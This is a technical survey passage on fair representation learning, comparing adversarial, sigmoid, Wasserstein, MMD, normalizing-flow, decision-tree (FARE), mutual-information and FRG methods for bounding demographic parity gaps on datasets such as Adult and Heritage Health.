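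Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti themselves warn in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021) that a squared-error adversary may miss nonlinear dependence. They replace it with a measure that sums the squared covariances between each component of z and functions of the attribute. They argue that this measure captures every kind of dependence if low-dimensional projections of the data are approximately normal. But when the attribute a is binary, every function of a is linear in a, so the measure again compares only the groups' averages and is zero on the XOR points.

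### How the closed-form methods did on the Adult data

The 2019 encoder reduced the 14 features in the Adult data to a single number per person. A logistic regression predicted income from that number with 84.1% accuracy, and a new two-layer network predicted sex with 67.4%. In tests of the 2021 method over five seeds, all five test adversaries, which had layers of only four and two units, scored 67.38%.

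Both papers treat this score as zero leakage, because 67.4% of the people in the test set are men. But they report plain accuracy, and even a perfect adversary can score 67.4% on a representation that reveals a great deal. Suppose z is 1 for every woman and for 48.4% of men, and 0 for the other men. Among people with z = 1 there are as many men as women, so no adversary can beat guessing "man" for everyone. Yet a lender who approved only people with z = 0 would accept 52% of men and no women. The papers' results neither show nor rule out this kind of leakage.

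The 2021 paper also reports a correlation of 0.03 between sex and income on the Adult data and concludes that removing sex should barely reduce accuracy. But 30.6% of men and about 11% of women in the data earn more than $50,000, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, so some trade-off is unavoidable.

The evidence for stability is stronger. On the German credit data (1,000 people, with age as the sensitive attribute), always guessing the more common age group is about 81% accurate. After ordinary adversarial training, newly trained logistic regressions recovered age with 87.1 ± 5.7% accuracy, at least as accurate as from the raw data. After training with the closed-form adversary, accuracy was 80.1 ± 1.5%. On photographs from CelebA, Sadeghi and colleagues needed two runs to get a reliable encoder, compared with five for gradient training. The advantage disappeared when the task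 was detecting smiles, which is nearly unrelated to sex, and every method could hide sex while still doing the task.

### The sigmoid metric

Kim and colleagues, whose stability tests came up earlier, simplify the adversary to a single sigmoid unit and score it by the difference between its average outputs for the two groups:

$$d_{sig}=\sup_{w,b}\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w\cdot z+b)\mid a=0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(w\cdot z+b)\mid a=1\big]\Big|$$

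The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Distances of this form, which take the largest difference in averages over a class of functions, are called integral probability metrics.

Kim's group proves that d_sig is zero only if the two groups have identical distributions. If d_sig is zero, every sigmoid has the same average in both groups. A sigmoid with very large weights is almost a step, which outputs 1 on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other, so every half-plane must contain the same share of each group. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, only identical distributions satisfy that.

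The XOR points show that the choice of loss matters as much as the choice of family. A logistic regression computes the same sigmoid of a weighted sum, but cross-entropy drives it to predict 1/2 for everyone. The sigmoid metric rewards the unit for cutting off the point (1, 1). With weights of t on both coordinates and a constant of −t, the difference in averages grows as follows:

| t | Difference in averages |
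|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.49 |

The score approaches 1/2, the most any half-plane can achieve here, so half of Δ remains as a family gap. Training still has to reach the large weights, and the score is flat at t = 0.

### Small but nonzero values

In practice d_sig is never exactly zero. Suppose z is a whole number from 1 to 200, with men spread evenly over the odd numbers and women over the even ones. A sigmoid can only rise or only fall, so it can do no better than cut between two neighboring numbers, and d_sig is 0.01. Checking whether z is even identifies everyone's sex, so Δ is 1. With more numbers, d_sig can be made as small as one likes while Δ stays at 1.

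A classifier that exploits this arrangement must switch its answer 199 times along the line. Limits on how sharply a classifier can vary rule this out, and that is how Kim's group obtains bounds. Write f(z) for the score a downstream model gives, and k for any fixed whole number. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(z)^k\mid a=0]-\mathbb{E}[f(z)^k\mid a=1]\big|\;\le\;C\,d_{sig}^{\,1/3}$$

for a class of functions that networks with one hidden layer approximate well. For functions with limits on their derivatives of every order, which include Gaussian-kernel models of bounded size, the bound improves to C·d_sig. The cube root is expensive, because reducing the first bound by a factor of ten requires reducing d_sig by a factor of a thousand.

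A producer can't turn these results into a certificate. The constant C depends on the class and on k, and the theorems don't give its value. The bounds also apply to average scores and their powers, whereas a demographic parity gap is measured on decisions. A lender who approves everyone with a score above 0.5 applies a step function to f, and neither class contains step functions. This also excludes decision trees and random forests, which are built from them.

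In the 2022 experiments, Kim and colleagues trained five kinds of downstream classifier on the frozen representations: linear models, Gaussian-kernel support vector machines and three small neural networks, but no trees. They reran LAFTR instead of copying its published results. On five medical conditions in the Heritage Health data, with a support vector machine as the classifier, the sigmoid method had a smaller parity gap than LAFTR for all five, at nearly the same accuracy. For one condition the gap was 5.5 points, compared with 10.3 for LAFTR and 11.0 with no fairness training. For another it was 13.8 points, compared with 17.0 and 30.2. Apart from sampling error, the 13.8-point gap is a lower bound on Δ, so the encoder had not made the groups indistinguishable.

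A single unit has few parameters, which keeps the estimation gap small and probably makes the optimization gap smaller than for a deep network.

### The Wasserstein adversary

In *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe an early failure of the standard approach. They trained both LAFTR and Edwards and Storkey's method on the Adult data with three-layer networks. The training adversaries could not predict sex, but new classifiers with the same architecture usually separated men and women well.

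Their alternative minimizes the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which equals the largest difference in average output over all functions whose slope is at most 1. Functions with a limited slope are called Lipschitz, and the limit K is their Lipschitz constant. It follows that any downstream model with constant K satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid a=0]-\mathbb{E}[f(z)\mid a=1]\big|\;\le\;K\,D_W$$

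Unlike Kim's bounds, this one has no unknown constant, but it is only useful if users' models are smooth. The optimal adversary generally jumps between 0 and 1, so no finite K covers it. Even smooth models can be steep enough to make the bound useless. In the earlier example with all men at 0 and all women at 0.001, D_W is 0.001. A logistic regression with weight 10,000 has a slope of up to 2,500, so the bound on the difference is 2.5, which doesn't restrict scores between 0 and 1. Standardizing z would increase D_W from 0.001 to 2 if the groups are equally large, whereas rescaling doesn't change Δ.

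The method does help with optimization. Because the adversary's slope is limited, it keeps giving the encoder a signal, whereas a cross-entropy adversary stops doing so once it becomes certain. Before each encoder update, Feng and colleagues can therefore train their adversary, which they call a critic, until its score stops changing, so that it doesn't lag behind the encoder.

But the critic they use is linear, with each weight between −c and c. The best such critic gives every component a weight of c or −c, and its score is c times the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' averages, so training only equalizes the averages. On the XOR points, the linear critic's score is 0, but the true Wasserstein distance is 2 because everyone in one group has to move a distance of 2 to reach the other. The theorem about D_W doesn't cover a representation that merely satisfies this critic.

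The tests used a regularized logistic regression as the downstream classifier, which is also linear apart from its final sigmoid. With race as the attribute, the average income score on the Adult data was between 0.237 and 0.240 for all five groups. The F1 score for predicting income, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.64 to 0.42. Equal average scores don't guarantee equal decisions. If every man scores 0.5 while half the women score 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the averages match, but a cutoff of 0.6 accepts half of the women and none of the men.

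### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses the functions of bounded size in a kernel's feature space. As with ridge regression, the best function has a formula, so there is no adversary to train:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(z_0,z_0')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z_1,z_1')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_0,z_1)$$

Here k measures the similarity of two representations, z₀ and z₀′ are the representations of two random members of group 0, and z₁ and z₁′ are those of two random members of group 1. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only for identical distributions. The table compares the measures in two cases where Δ is 1. The measures have different scales, so the relevant comparison is whether each value is close to zero, which would count as success in training.

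| Measure | XOR points | Groups at 0 and 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by linear ridge regression | 0 | 1 without a penalty, almost 0 with one |
| Sigmoid metric | 0.5 | 1 |
| Linear critic with weights up to 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Wasserstein distance | 2 | 0.001 |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 | 0.86 | 0.001 |

MMD removes the adversary's optimization gap but, like the Wasserstein distance, can be tiny even when the groups are perfectly separable. It has done well in at least one demanding test. *Fair Representation* (2021) combined MMD with a reconstruction loss on the Adult data and attacked the frozen representation with a new seven-layer network, each layer eight times as wide as the input. The network's balanced accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 84.6% on a representation trained without a fairness term, which corresponds to a discrepancy of 15 points instead of 69.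 This result is more informative than the 67.4% in the closed-form experiments because the adversary was much stronger and the accuracy is balanced.

### Focal entropy and its inherited baselines

*Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, July 2025) changes the encoder's target. Its focal entropy adapts MaxEnt-ARL's target to attributes with many values, such as a person's identity. For each input, it picks the values that are easiest to confuse with the true one and pushes the adversary towards equal probabilities within that set and, separately, within the rest. The method also splits the representation into two parts, one for the task and one to absorb the private information, and discards the second after training.

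Focal entropy changes neither the adversary family nor how well training searches it. For a binary attribute, it doesn't change the target either. On the Adult dataset, Klein and Nabi make the set of similar values as large as the number of groups, so the set includes both sexes and focal entropy reduces to ordinary entropy.

They did test with new adversaries. On CelebA, a new classifier identified the person in 0.7% of photographs, and one with about twice the capacity of the training adversary did so in 0.9%. Both rates are low, but with 10,177 celebrities they are roughly 70 and 90 times the rate from guessing. CIFAR-100 contains images in 100 classes, and the task is to predict which of 20 broader categories an image belongs to while hiding its class. The new adversary identified the class 16% of the time. Each category contains five classes, so predicting the category with the reported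 82% accuracy and then guessing among its classes would give the right class 16.4% of the time. Nearly all of that leak therefore comes from the category information that the task requires.

The Adult result is harder to believe. Klein and Nabi list 62% adversary accuracy as the best result in their comparison, but always guessing "man" scores about 67%. If 62% is plain accuracy, the test adversary failed. If it is balanced accuracy, a classifier using the representation could have a parity gap of 24 points. In a separate comparison on the same data, their income classifier had a parity gap of 13 points, so at least that version of the representation still distinguished the sexes.

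Klein and Nabi state that they took all the results in their main comparisons, except their own, from earlier papers. Most of the Adult figures match, after rounding, the table that Sadeghi and colleagues published in 2019. That table gives 65.5% recovery of sex for MaxEnt-ARL. Klein and Nabi's 2025 paper repeats it as 65%, although the 2021 attacks described earlier had already reached 85%. The two papers differ on at least one figure for face photographs under varying light. The 2019 table lists 40% recovery of the lighting direction for MaxEnt-ARL, and the 2025 table lists 57%, which makes the new method's 20% look better.

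## Upper bounds that hold for every downstream classifier

A certificate is a computed upper bound on the demographic parity gap of every downstream classifier, with its assumptions stated. An adversary's score doesn't provide such a bound, however well the producer trains the adversary. In 2023 Jovanović and colleagues set out what a practical certificate requires. It must hold with high probability for the finite sample that the producer has, and it must assume nothing about the distribution of the data or the models that users train. It must also be below 1 on real data, because no gap can be larger than 1 anyway. Of the four methods below, only theirs meets all of these requirements, but it needs a coarse representation to do so.

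### Invertible encoders

An ordinary encoder makes Δ hard to compute because it can send many records to the same z. Fair normalizing flows, which Balunović and colleagues proposed in 2021, use a separate invertible encoder for each group. Each z then comes from exactly one possible record in group 0 and one in group 1. If r_a(x) is the density of the original records in group a, the density of z in that group is

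$$p_a(z)=r_a\big(f_a^{-1}(z)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f_a^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

The first factor is the density at the record that produced z. The determinant corrects for how much the encoder squeezes or stretches the space around that record.

Suppose one feature follows a standard normal distribution in group 0 and a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in group 1. The encoder leaves group 0 unchanged. For group 1, it subtracts 2 and halves the result. In group 1, z = 0 then comes from x = 2, where the density is 0.20. Halving the values doubles the density, so the density of z at 0 is 0.40, the same as in group 0. The two densities also agree everywhere else, so Δ is 0.

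In practice, flows chain several layers. In the type that Balunović's group used for continuous data, each layer leaves some of the numbers unchanged and uses them to compute how much to scale and shift the others. Such a layer is easy to undo, and the determinant is the product of the scales.

Once the producer knows both densities, the optimal adversary needs no training. It guesses whichever group makes z more likely, and its discrepancy is Δ. To estimate that discrepancy, the producer draws n records from each group, encodes them and counts the guesses. By Hoeffding's inequality, Δ is at most the measured value plus ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

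$$n\;\ge\;\frac{-2\ln\!\big((1-\sqrt{1-\delta})/2\big)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For ε = δ = 0.05 this gives about 3,500 records per group, the same number as for any fixed test adversary. But here the adversary is the best possible, so its score plus the margin is an upper bound on Δ. A producer who has the densities can draw as many artificial records from them as needed, so sample size is hardly an obstacle.

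The optimal adversary answers yes or no, which gives the encoder no useful gradient. Training therefore minimizes a smooth substitute:

$$\gamma\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0)\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{clf}$$

The bracket is the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, and γ now runs from 0 to 1. For each batch, the program encodes people from both groups and averages the difference between their log-densities under the two distributions. The substitute errs in the right direction, since

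$$\Delta^2\;\le\;\tfrac14\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0)\big]$$

For example, if the bracketed term falls to 0.04, Δ is at most 0.10. Training also has no adversary, so it can't cycle, and Balunović's group found the results generally insensitive to the random seed.

### Matching categories on the Adult data

For the Adult result, Balunović et al. calculated the best invertible encoder directly instead of using this training procedure. They could do this because they kept only categorical columns of the dataset, seven in total, including occupation, education and marital status. The encoder sorts the possible records by how common they are in each group and pairs them across the groups in that order.

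In the four-value example from the section on lower bounds, men had the values A, B, C and D at rates of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and women had them at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. If the encoder gives women with D the same code as men with A, women with C the same code as men with B, and so on, the rates match and Δ falls from 0.40 to 0. But if A is a well-paid occupation and D a badly paid one, each code mixes high earners of one sex with low earners of the other and no longer helps to predict income. The researchers therefore calculated a second encoder that pairs only records with the same predicted label. The final method picks between the two pairings at random, and γ sets the probability of each.

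On Adult, the resulting bound was 61.12%, so by this calculation no adversary could exceed that balanced accuracy and no downstream classifier could have a parity gap above 22 points. The best reported attack reached 59.56%, which corresponds to a gap of 19 points if that figure is also a balanced accuracy. A classifier predicted income from the representation with 84.43% accuracy, compared with about 86% for the three adversarial methods whose representations leaked far more. Dropping columns probably explains part of the difference, since a network trained on the seven columns with no fairness constraint scored 84.4%, while one trained on all the features scored 85.0%.

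Lowering Δ reduced accuracy more where the label and the sensitive attribute were closely related. On Communities and Crime, the task was to predict whether a community's violent crime rate was above the median, with its racial composition as the sensitive attribute. Lowering Δ from 1.00 to 0.53 reduced accuracy from 85% to 83%, but lowering it to 0.23 reduced accuracy to 69%.

Each encoder is invertible, so the representation and the group together preserve all the information in a record. The producer therefore needs no decoder when future tasks are unknown. On the Heritage Health data, the researchers trained flows to predict a patient's chance of surviving ten years, with patients grouped by whether they were over or under 60, and then reused the flows to predict other conditions. Δ fell from 0.99 to 0.31. Accuracy stayed at 73.8% for one new condition and fell from 75.4% to 73.1% for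 another.

The method also requires the producer to know the sensitive attribute of everyone it encodes, including the people users later make decisions about. Using one flow for everybody doesn't solve this, because a single invertible function can't remove information about the attribute. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limit in *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows*, which takes roughly that approach. They train one flow on the whole population and another on a chosen group, then pass every record forward through the first and backward through the second. The combined encoder is still a single invertible function, so an adversary can invert it and predict the attribute from the original record, and Δ doesn't change. They report that their encoder helps in practice by obfuscating the difference between groups, which is also how Gupta's group described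 the encoders that they broke by rescaling.

### When the densities are wrong

The guarantee for fair normalizing flows depends on the accuracy of the densities r₀ and r₁, which producers usually have to estimate. Balunović's group prove that if each estimate is within ε/2 of the true density in total variation, the true Δ exceeds the computed one by at most ε. They add that the constants needed to calculate ε often can't be obtained.

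In the one-feature example, suppose the producer believes that group 1 has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is 2.2. The encoder matches the believed distributions perfectly, so the computed Δ is 0, but the encoded values for group 1 have a standard deviation of 1.1 and the true Δ is about 0.05. Small errors accumulate across features, so with 20 independent features, each misjudged by the same 10%, the true Δ would be about 0.24 while the computed Δ would still be 0.

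To check their upper bounds, the researchers trained attacker networks with two hidden layers of 50 units on the encoded real data, and the bounds held. This is some evidence against gross errors in the densities. But a trained attacker gives only a lower bound on Δ, so the result can't prove that the upper bounds are correct.

Jovanović's group, which includes Balunović, made this the main objection two years later. Estimating a density with a known error requires restrictive assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the density can change from point to point. The 2021 paper suggests that regulators could set rules for density estimation and industrial partners would carry it out. That would establish who is responsible for the estimates but wouldn't make them more accurate.

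### A representation with a finite number of values

FARE, the method that Jovanović's group proposed, uses a decision tree as its encoder. The tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 24 or have a bachelor's degree, and everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same representation. With k leaves, z has only k possible values, called cells. This removes most of the detail in z, but it lets the producer estimate the mix of groups in each cell by counting.

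An ordinary decision tree picks questions that separate the labels. FARE adds a term for the sensitive attribute, and each question minimizes

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Gini}_y+\gamma\,(0.5-\mathrm{Gini}_a)$$

where Gini is 2p(1 − p) for a leaf in which a share p of people have the label, or belong to group 1. The program averages it over the leaves, weighted by size. The average for a is highest when every leaf has the same mix of groups as the whole population, which is what hiding the group requires.

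The certificate comes from writing the optimal adversary's balanced accuracy as a sum over cells:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(z_i)\,\max\!\left(\frac{P(a=0\mid z_i)}{2P(a=0)},\;\frac{P(a=1\mid z_i)}{2P(a=1)}\right)$$

Each of these probabilities is a proportion, and statisticians have had exact confidence limits for proportions since the 1930s. FARE replaces each quantity with a conservative limit and divides a total error probability of 5% among three steps.

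For an invented example with two cells, suppose the training set contains 50,000 people, half of them men. A separate validation set of 10,000 people falls into the cells like this:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| Women | 2,700 | 2,300 |
| Share of the larger group | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Upper limit on that share | 56.5% | 59.3% |
| Limit after allowing for group sizes | 57.2% | 60.1% |

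In this sample, 66% of men and 54% of women are in cell 1, so the worst classifier accepts cell 1, rejects cell 2 and has a parity gap of 12 points. The certificate has to be higher than that, because the gap may be larger in the population than in the sample.

1. The training set shows that men's share of the population is between 49.4% and 50.6%, with an error probability of 0.5%. The smallest share either group could have is therefore 49.4%, which raises each cell's term by a factor of about 1.013.
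2. The validation set gives an upper limit on the larger group's share in each cell, with an error probability of 4% for all the cells together. Multiplying by 1.013 gives the last row of the table.
3. A third set of 10,000 people shows how common the cells are. If 60% fall in cell 1, the weighted average of the last row is 58.4%, including a tiny allowance for an error probability of 0.5%.

Doubling 58.4% and subtracting 100% gives 16.8 points, and with 95% confidence no classifier built on these cells has a larger gap. With a tenth as many people in every set and the same proportions, the certificate would be about 28 points. The second step needs people who were not used to train the tree, because the tree's questions were chosen to make the cells look balanced on the training set.

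The calculation assumes nothing about the distribution of the records. It also needs no trained adversary, because the worst classifier is a list of the cells it accepts. All three gaps between an adversary's score and Δ therefore disappear, apart from the 5% chance of an unlucky sample. That 5% applies to one tree chosen before the count. A producer who certifies 20 trees and publishes the one with the lowest number would have to divide the error probability by 20, which makes each certificate somewhat looser.

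### How tight FARE's certificates are

In their 2023 experiments, Jovanović's group examined one representation of the Heritage Health data, with age over or under 60 as the sensitive attribute. A small neural network predicted the ten-year survival index with 79.3% accuracy and had a parity gap of 26.2 points. The certified upper bound on the gap was 39.1 points. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same cells, including logistic regressions, random forests, decision trees and larger networks. Half were trained to predict the index and half to discriminate by age. Some had larger gaps than the original network, including some trained only for accuracy, but every gap was below 39.1 points.

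So part of the 13-point difference between the network and the certificate was real, because other users could train classifiers with larger gaps than the first network's. A producer who published 26.2 as the representation's parity gap would have misled them. The test provides less evidence about whether the certificate is valid, since the largest gap on any given sample follows directly from the counts and no trained classifier can exceed it. If the certificate failed, the cause would be an unrepresentative sample, which training more classifiers on the same data wouldn't reveal.

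More cells preserve more detail but loosen the certificate. In a separate test with settings that favored accuracy, raising the maximum number of cells had these effects:

| Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured parity gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.6% | 8.1 points | 13.8 points |
| 8 | 80.2% | 8.0 points | 16.3 points |
| 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 points | 30.3 points |

The certificate grows because each cell contains fewer people, which widens its limits, and because a malicious user has more cells to choose from. The parity gap measured for one classifier built without malicious intent fell over the same range, so it did not reveal either problem.

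The difference is even larger when users predict something the tree was not built for. Jovanović's group encoded the Heritage Health data and predicted five medical conditions, looking for the most accurate result with a measured gap of at most 20 points, and then at most 5:

| Condition code | Certificate with a gap of at most 20 | Accuracy | Certificate with a gap of at most 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
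| MISCHRT | 73 points | 79.3% | 57 points | 78.7% |
| NEUMENT | 72 points | 73.2% | 43 points | 72.1% |
| ARTHSPIN | 55 points | 74.4% | 12 points | 69.5% |
| METAB3 | 48 points | 69.8% | 12 points | 66.1% |
| MSC2A3 | 48 points | 67.4% | 12 points | 63.0% |

The MISCHRT classifier had a gap of at most 5 points on a representation with a certificate of 57. FCRL, the method from Gupta's group, scored 78.6% on that condition at every permitted gap, which is probably the score for giving everyone the same answer. Such a classifier has no parity gap, however much the cells reveal about age. The certificate describes the representation, so a classifier trained on it for another purpose might have a gap ten times larger.

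The loss of detail lowered accuracy only slightly on the tasks the trees were built for, where FARE's most accurate models were within 1.5 points of a classifier trained on the raw data. It could lower accuracy more on new tasks. For ARTHSPIN with a gap of up to 20 points, the sigmoid method reached 78.3% accuracy, compared with FARE's 74.4%. On census data from California, FARE ran in 3 seconds on one processor core, while the four other methods timed took between 19 and 57 minutes with a graphics card.

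The counting procedure works for any encoder with a finite number of outputs. Jovanović et al. tried it with k-means, which clusters similar records without regard to the sensitive attribute. The certificates were valid but high because k-means is not designed to balance the sensitive groups.

### A limit on mutual information

The theorem that Gupta and colleagues proved in 2021 links the parity gap to the mutual information between z and a. If π is the share of people in group 1 and d is the parity gap of any classifier that uses only z, then

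$$I(z;a)\;\ge\;(1-\pi)\,\psi(\pi d)+\pi\,\psi\big((1-\pi)d\big)$$

Here ψ(v) is the larger of two expressions:

$$\ln(2+v)-\ln(2-v)-\frac{2v}{2+v}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{v^2\,(144+8v^2+v^4)}{288}$$

The right-hand side increases with d, so an upper bound on the information gives an upper bound on the gap. For small gaps, the right-hand side is close to π(1 − π)d²/2.

The proof first shows that d is at most V, the total absolute difference between the groups' densities. The mutual information is a weighted average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from each group's distribution to that of the whole population. An inequality from 1975 gives the smallest possible divergence for a given V, so the mutual information limits how large V, and therefore d, can be.

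The resulting limit is very strict. In October 2025 Luo and colleagues calculated that to guarantee a gap of at most 20 points on the Adult data, the information about sex must be at most 0.0044 nats, out of a possible 0.64. This is much stricter than necessary, because V counts every difference between the densities twice, once where group 0 is denser and once where group 1 is. The gap is therefore at most V/2, so d on the right-hand side becomes 2d. This raises the permitted information to about 0.018 nats, which is four times as much but still less than 3% of the maximum.

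The harder problem is to obtain an upper limit on the information at all. Gupta's group start from an identity that holds when the encoder computes z from x and some independent noise:

$$I(z;a)=I(z;x)-I(z;x\mid a)$$

The first term is the information that z contains about the whole record. A formula that compares each person's distribution of z with a standard normal distribution gives an upper bound on this term. The second term is the information that z contains about the record once the group is known, and it needs a lower bound, which comes from contrastive estimation. A scoring function receives a record and M representations from the same group and is trained to pick out the one that belongs to the record, and the lower bound rises as the function gets better at this.

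An upper bound minus a lower bound is a valid upper bound, but it includes the errors of both terms. The contrastive estimate also can't exceed ln M, where M is the number of representations to choose from. For M = 128, that is 4.85 nats. If z carried 8 nats about people within each group, the upper bound on I(z; a) would be above 3 nats even with a perfect scoring function, although z can't carry more than 0.69 nats about sex. The upper bound can therefore be low only if z reveals little about anybody or M is very large.

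Gupta's group also found that training worked better when they subtracted the second term twice, so they made this their default. This is a legitimate way to get better representations, and theirs did well in the comparison of income classifiers on Adult. But the quantity they minimize is then no longer an upper bound on the information. A producer could calculate the proper bound after training but would still have to add an allowance for sampling error. Jovanović's group conclude that this line of work produces no strict certificate.

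Luo's group tested a strict version on Adult. To be safe, they used a simpler limit, capping all the information z has about a person at 0.0044 nats. The representations met the target of 20 points, with measured gaps close to zero, but income predictions were poor. This was to be expected, because the uncertainty about whether someone in the Adult data earns over $50,000 is about 0.56 nats, and a representation that carries 0.0044 nats in total can remove less than 1% of it.

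### A separate adversary and a statistical test

Luo's group therefore bases its main method, FRG, on an adversary. The producer chooses a maximum parity gap ε and an error probability δ. FRG splits the training data into a large set for building the encoder and a small set for testing it, then returns either the encoder or the message "No Solution Found".

1. On the large set, FRG trains an encoder and decoder to reconstruct the records, under the constraint that an adversary's estimated discrepancy stays below ε. The adversary gets between one and ten updates for each change to the encoder. To avoid overfitting, the constraint uses an inflated estimate, twice the ordinary one in the main experiments.
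2. FRG freezes the encoder and trains a separate adversary on the same large set.
3. It runs that adversary on the small set, pairs people from group 0 with people from group 1, and records the difference between the adversary's outputs for each pair. A Student's t interval around the average difference gives an upper limit on the adversary's discrepancy.
4. If the limit is at most ε, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns nothing, and it doesn't try a second encoder on the same test data, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

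The small set is a tenth of the training data. On Adult, that is about 2,500 people, enough for about 800 pairs. If the adversary's outputs were binary and evenly split, the margin of error at δ = 0.1 would be about 4 points.

In the 2025 experiments, Luo's group tested FRG on three datasets: Adult, Heritage Health with sex as the attribute, and California census records with marital status in five classes. They drew 20 training sets from each and fixed δ at 0.1. FRG kept the gap within ε in at least 90% of the runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. For Adult and Heritage Health, ε ranged from 4 to 16 points.

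LAFTR, Gupta's method and two of the other four methods exceeded the limit much more often, even though the researchers had tuned them to satisfy it on validation data. This happened particularly for small ε and when the downstream task was to predict the sensitive attribute. FARE mostly stayed within the limit on all three datasets, and ICVAE, which penalizes an estimate of the mutual information, mostly did so on Adult and Heritage Health. FRG's predictions tended to be more accurate than those of both. FARE's certificates were often several times larger than ε.

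Twenty runs can't establish a failure rate of 10% precisely. With no failures in 20 runs, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and with two failures it could be as high as 28%. The count is also a lower bound on the true number of failures, because it includes only the gaps that the downstream networks in the experiment found.

On Adult, with the very strict settings of ε at 3.5 points and δ at 0.01, FRG found no solution when it inflated the estimate by a factor of 1.5 or less. With factors of 1.75 and 2, it returned encoders in at least 90% of runs, but the AUROC for downstream predictions was only 0.59, where 0.5 is random guessing. With larger factors, the AUROC was 0.50.

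FRG's theorem guarantees that the encoder satisfies the limit with probability at least 1 − δ if the adversary in the test is optimal. Luo's group state this assumption and approximate the optimal adversary with an independently trained network. Without the assumption, the test shows only that this network's discrepancy is probably below ε. The test closes the estimation gap but leaves the family gap and the optimization gap unchanged.

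A bad adversary even makes the test easier to pass. If an adversary gives everyone the same output, its discrepancy is zero with no sampling variation, so the interval has no width and any encoder passes. In the one-bit example from the first section, the best adversary under ordinary cross-entropy predicts "group 0" for everyone, so the test would certify a gap of zero when the true Δ is 0.37. If the test used the adversary's probabilities instead of its predicted labels, it would measure 0.14. Weighting the groups equally would fix this example, but it wouldn't help a logistic regression on the XOR points.

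### Choosing between them

| Method | What the encoder must be | What the bound depends on | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair normalizing flows | Invertible, with one encoder per group | Accurate densities for the original records | The producer must know everyone's sensitive attribute |
| FARE | Limited to k different outputs | A held-out random sample, with 95% confidence | Lost detail, and loose certificates when k is large |
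| Mutual information | Noisy | A valid upper estimate of the information, including sampling error | Very little information about anyone can remain |
| FRG | Any trainable encoder | An optimal adversary, and enough people for the t-test | Sometimes no encoder at all, and no protection against better adversaries |

All four also assume that future users will apply the representation to the same population. When Jovanović's group trained FARE on 2015 California records and tested it on 2016 records, the results were somewhat worse.

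For a producer who can't control the users, FARE's certificate is the easiest to defend, because anyone can check it by counting people in cells. FRG is more useful as a demanding test than as a certificate. It checks an encoder once, on new people, and reports when the encoder fails, which few adversarial methods do. Its result would be more convincing if the producer replaced the single network with the strongest of many different attackers and widened the interval to account for having picked the strongest.

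A producer could also combine adversarial training with FARE's count. After training an encoder against an adversary, they could cluster its outputs into a few dozen cells, publish only each person's cell, and certify the cells on held-out data. The certificate would depend only on the counts, so it would hold even if the adversary had learned nothing. Akbari's group described a theoretical guarantee for Obliviator, their 2026 erasure method, as an open problem, and the same step would certify its output too. The clusters would discard detail, as FARE's trees do, and the cells might still separate the groups if the encoder had only obfuscated the attribute. In that case the certified bound would be high, and the producer would know about the problem before publishing.

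## Whether a recoverable attribute leads to unequal decisions

A certificate limits the demographic parity gap of every classifier that anyone could train on z, including many that nobody would want to train. Researchers disagree about whether producers should aim for this much protection. Luo and colleagues argue that they should, because producers are responsible for ensuring fairness so that any consumer can safely use the representation for any task. A representation fails this standard if even one adversary can recover sex from it, whatever ordinary users do with it.

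The opposing view is that researchers should measure the fairness of predictions directly, because ordinary users want to predict repayment or disease, not sex. Parikh and colleagues argue that a recoverable attribute doesn't by itself explain unfair diagnoses. If a disease has different symptoms in men and women, a model that encodes only the symptoms will still reveal something about a patient's sex.

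### One representation, two lenders

Suppose z has two entries, a person's sex and whether they have ever missed a payment. Half of the men and half of the women have missed one. The sex entry separates the groups completely, so Δ is 1. Two lenders train classifiers on z, and each accepts everyone who is more likely than not to repay. The repayment rates are invented.

| | Car loan | Credit card |
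|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate, people who never missed a payment | 90% | 90% |
| Repayment rate, men who missed one | 40% | 40% |
| Repayment rate, women who missed one | 40% | 60% |
| Men accepted | 50% | 50% |
| Women accepted | 50% | 100% |
| Parity gap | 0 points | 50 points |

The car lender's classifier has no parity gap, although z fully reveals the group, because knowing a person's sex adds nothing useful to the payment record. The credit card lender's gap is 50 points because sex helps predict who repays a credit card, though this lender's intentions are no worse. A malicious lender who accepted only men would have a gap of 100 points.

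Direct measurement has to cover the task that users will actually perform. A producer who measured the car lender's gap could reasonably publish z if only that lender would use it, but would mislead buyers by selling it to everyone. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) trained representations with one label and tested them on others. On the Heritage Health data, predicting a weakly related label from a supposedly fair representation could produce a larger parity gap than the baseline with no fairness training.

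### Leakage and fairness in text classifiers

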